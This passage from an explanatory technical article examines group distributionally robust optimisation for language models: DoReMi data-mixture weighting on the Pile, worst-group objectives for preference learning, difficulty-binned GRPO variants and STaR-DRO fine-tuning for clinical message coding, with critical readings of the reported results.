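The new mix increased the shares of some sources and reduced those of others, with both large and small sources in each group. Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, rose from 11% of the data to 61%, and YouTube subtitles rose from 0.4% to 5.0%. Mathematics exercises fell from 2.0% to 0.2%, and full-text medical papers fell from 10.7% to 0.5%.

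Even so, the large model's loss fell on all 22 sources. Improving on the default mix therefore did not require a trade-off between sources, and the new mix resembles model C in the earlier example, which had the lowest or joint lowest loss on every mode. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that learning from the text in between transfers to the rest. But a model might lose rare facts without this showing in its average loss on each source. The threshold effect that Gu and colleagues found with biographies suggests that this could happen when a source's share falls so far.

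The result depended on the size of the proxy. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss on held-out text, with every source weighted equally.

| Proxy used to set the mix | Average loss | Loss on the worst source |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mix) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million parameters | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

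The largest proxy and the 280-million-parameter one gave high weight to different collections of web pages, but every mix in the table beat the default on all 22 sources. The Pile's creators chose its default proportions by judgement, and these may have been easy to improve on. On another dataset, with eight sources and equal weights as the baseline, one round of DoReMi brought no clear gain in accuracy. A second round, which used the first round's mix as its reference, produced a mix that performed as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

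Group DRO worked less well for training the proxy itself. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model on every source, averaging 2.02 compared with 1.87. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the proxy's mix reached 1.83. Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling a source's loss works less well than drawing more examples from it. Their results therefore support group DRO more for choosing data than for training language models.

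These figures also come from the designers. The public re-implementation that they link to is Xie's own, so it isn't an independent check.

### People who disagree

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If people disagree, an averaged reward model may reflect only the majority's preferences.

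Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from people who prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% from people who prefer B. If the reward model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to assign a single probability $p$ to "A is better". Its average loss is

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The loss is then 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. The reward model has described the population correctly, but a language model that always picks the answer with the higher score will give everyone A.

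Minimising the worst group's loss gives $p = 0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. The reward model then scores A and B equally, which does not help the language model satisfy either group. A worst-group objective is more useful when a compromise answer exists. For example, a third answer, C, might be worth 0.8 to both groups, while A and B are each worth 1 to the people who prefer them and 0 to the others.

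| Answer | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Choosing by average value gives A whenever the majority exceeds 80%, while choosing by the value to the worse-off group gives C at any split. Finding C this way requires a separate estimate of what each group values, because a single reward model combines both groups' preferences.

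*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Since focusing on the worst group can harm average performance, the paper also gives a compromise between the two:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g.$$

Here $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$, $\mu_g$ is a weight chosen in advance, and $\chi$ runs from 0 (only the average) to 1 (only the worst group). Applying the same formula to the probability $p$ above, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, gives a best value of $0.9(1-\chi)$ until this falls to 0.5. At $\chi = 0.2$, the best value is 0.72. Above about $\chi = 0.44$, it stays at 0.5, the same as under the pure worst-group objective, so an intermediate $\chi$ does not always give a compromise.

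The groups here are sets of people, and someone has to decide which differences between people matter and record them with the comparisons. Averaging within each group again hides the preferences of members who disagree with the rest. Choosing $\chi$ also requires a judgement about how much each group's wishes should count, and collecting more comparisons cannot settle that.

### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

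Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems whose answers a program can check. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt's score is its reward minus the mean reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. The "group" in GRPO is the set of attempts at one problem, not a group in the sense of group DRO.

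Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add groups based on difficulty. They track how often the model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts, and sort the problems into ten bins by this rate. The model's own performance therefore defines the groups, and a problem changes bins as the model improves. They test two methods separately:

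- **Prompt-GDRO** multiplies the scores of all attempts in a bin by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's recent average loss, up to a maximum of 15.
- **Rollout-GDRO** gives some bins more attempts per problem than others, while keeping the average at four.

The theory behind Rollout-GDRO is that more attempts make the training signal less noisy. If the variance of the signal from one attempt is $v_b$ in bin $b$, the best number of attempts is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, an average of four attempts is best divided into two for the first bin and six for the second. This lowers the average variance from 1.25 to 1.00 without increasing the total number of attempts.

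Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper's headline figures are larger because they are relative, so its 13.13% for the middle model is a rise of 7.4 points. The comparison, carried out by the method's designers, uses the best checkpoint of each run and does not report variation between runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

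These gains do not show that the method helps with the hardest problems. On average over the later part of training, Prompt-GDRO gave most weight to bins that the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time, whereas a worst-group objective based on error rates would favour the bin that the model almost never solved. This may be because, in the formulas, the loss that sets the weights is the negative of the average score for a problem, plus a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The scores for a problem always average zero, whatever proportion of the attempts is correct, so only the penalty remains at the first update after each batch of attempts. If the code follows the formulas, the weights mostly do not measure difficulty.

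Extra weight would have limited effect on the hardest problems. If all four attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero, and multiplying by 15 leaves it at zero. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, only about 4% of sets of four contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 87.5% for a problem that it solves half the time. Concentrating on problems of medium difficulty may therefore be a sensible use of computation, but it has a different aim from protecting the worst group.

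A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark does report worst-group accuracy, which was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on fixed classes of problem, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. These results are more direct evidence for a worst-group benefit than the main comparison, but the experiment was preliminary.

### Label categories in fine-tuning

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) applies a modified group DRO to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct outputs. The model finds passages in messages between patients and clinicians and labels each with one of nine codes, such as shared decision-making, and one of 38 sub-codes. The groups follow the annotators' codebook. Overfitting is a much greater risk than in pretraining because the model trains on only 1,268 sentences and sees each one three times.

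STaR-DRO changes the usual algorithm in three main ways. It smooths each group's loss over many batches, so one unusual batch has less influence. It can set a group's adversarial weight to exactly zero, whereas ordinary group DRO always leaves some weight on every group. It also converts these weights into multipliers that never fall below 1, to help hard groups without suppressing easy ones.

The method only partly achieves that aim, because it divides the weighted loss by the sum of the multipliers. With nine groups and a maximum multiplier of 10, a group with 40% of the adversarial weight would have a multiplier of about 4.9. In a batch with one example from this group and two with a multiplier of 1, the example from this group would have 71% of the weight and the others about 15% each, down from 33%.

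The table gives F1 scores for codes, multiplied by 100, for four sizes of the Llama model.

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse. STaR-DRO raised code scores by one to two points over ordinary fine-tuning, except in the smallest model, where it lowered them slightly. Fodeh and colleagues nevertheless claim that code scores improved at all four sizes. Sub-code scores did improve at every size, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

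They measured performance by group mainly through validation loss. For the 3-billion-parameter model, these losses show that rarity and difficulty were different problems:

| Training | Loss on rare codes | Loss on frequent codes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.313 | 0.358 |
| Standard group DRO | 0.286 | 0.332 |
| STaR-DRO | 0.286 | 0.309 |

Rare codes had lower loss than frequent ones even under ordinary fine-tuning. STaR-DRO did no better than standard group DRO on the rare codes, but it did better on the frequent ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, loss fell most on the second most common code, from 0.496 to 0.247. Standard group DRO also lowered both losses in the table, but it reduced the F1 score for codes by 2.1 points, so a lower group loss did not guarantee better labels.

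Fodeh and colleagues compared five ways of forming groups: by code, by sub-code, by pairs of the two, by the number of labels in an example, and by all of these combined. They also compared measuring loss over a whole output with measuring it for each labelled passage. Grouping by code and measuring each passage separately worked best, but similar groupings gave similar results. The choice mattered far more in the earlier classifier experiments, which had a planted spurious correlation. This task has none, so the similar results here are weak evidence about tasks that do.

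Regularisation mattered here too, as raising the weight penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered STaR-DRO's validation loss on all nine codes and narrowed the range of losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. STaR-DRO had a lower loss than ordinary fine-tuning in 70 of 72 combinations of model and code across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which suggests that the effect is not specific to one type of model. The tests all used the designers' own dataset, however, and do not show whether the effect would hold for another task.
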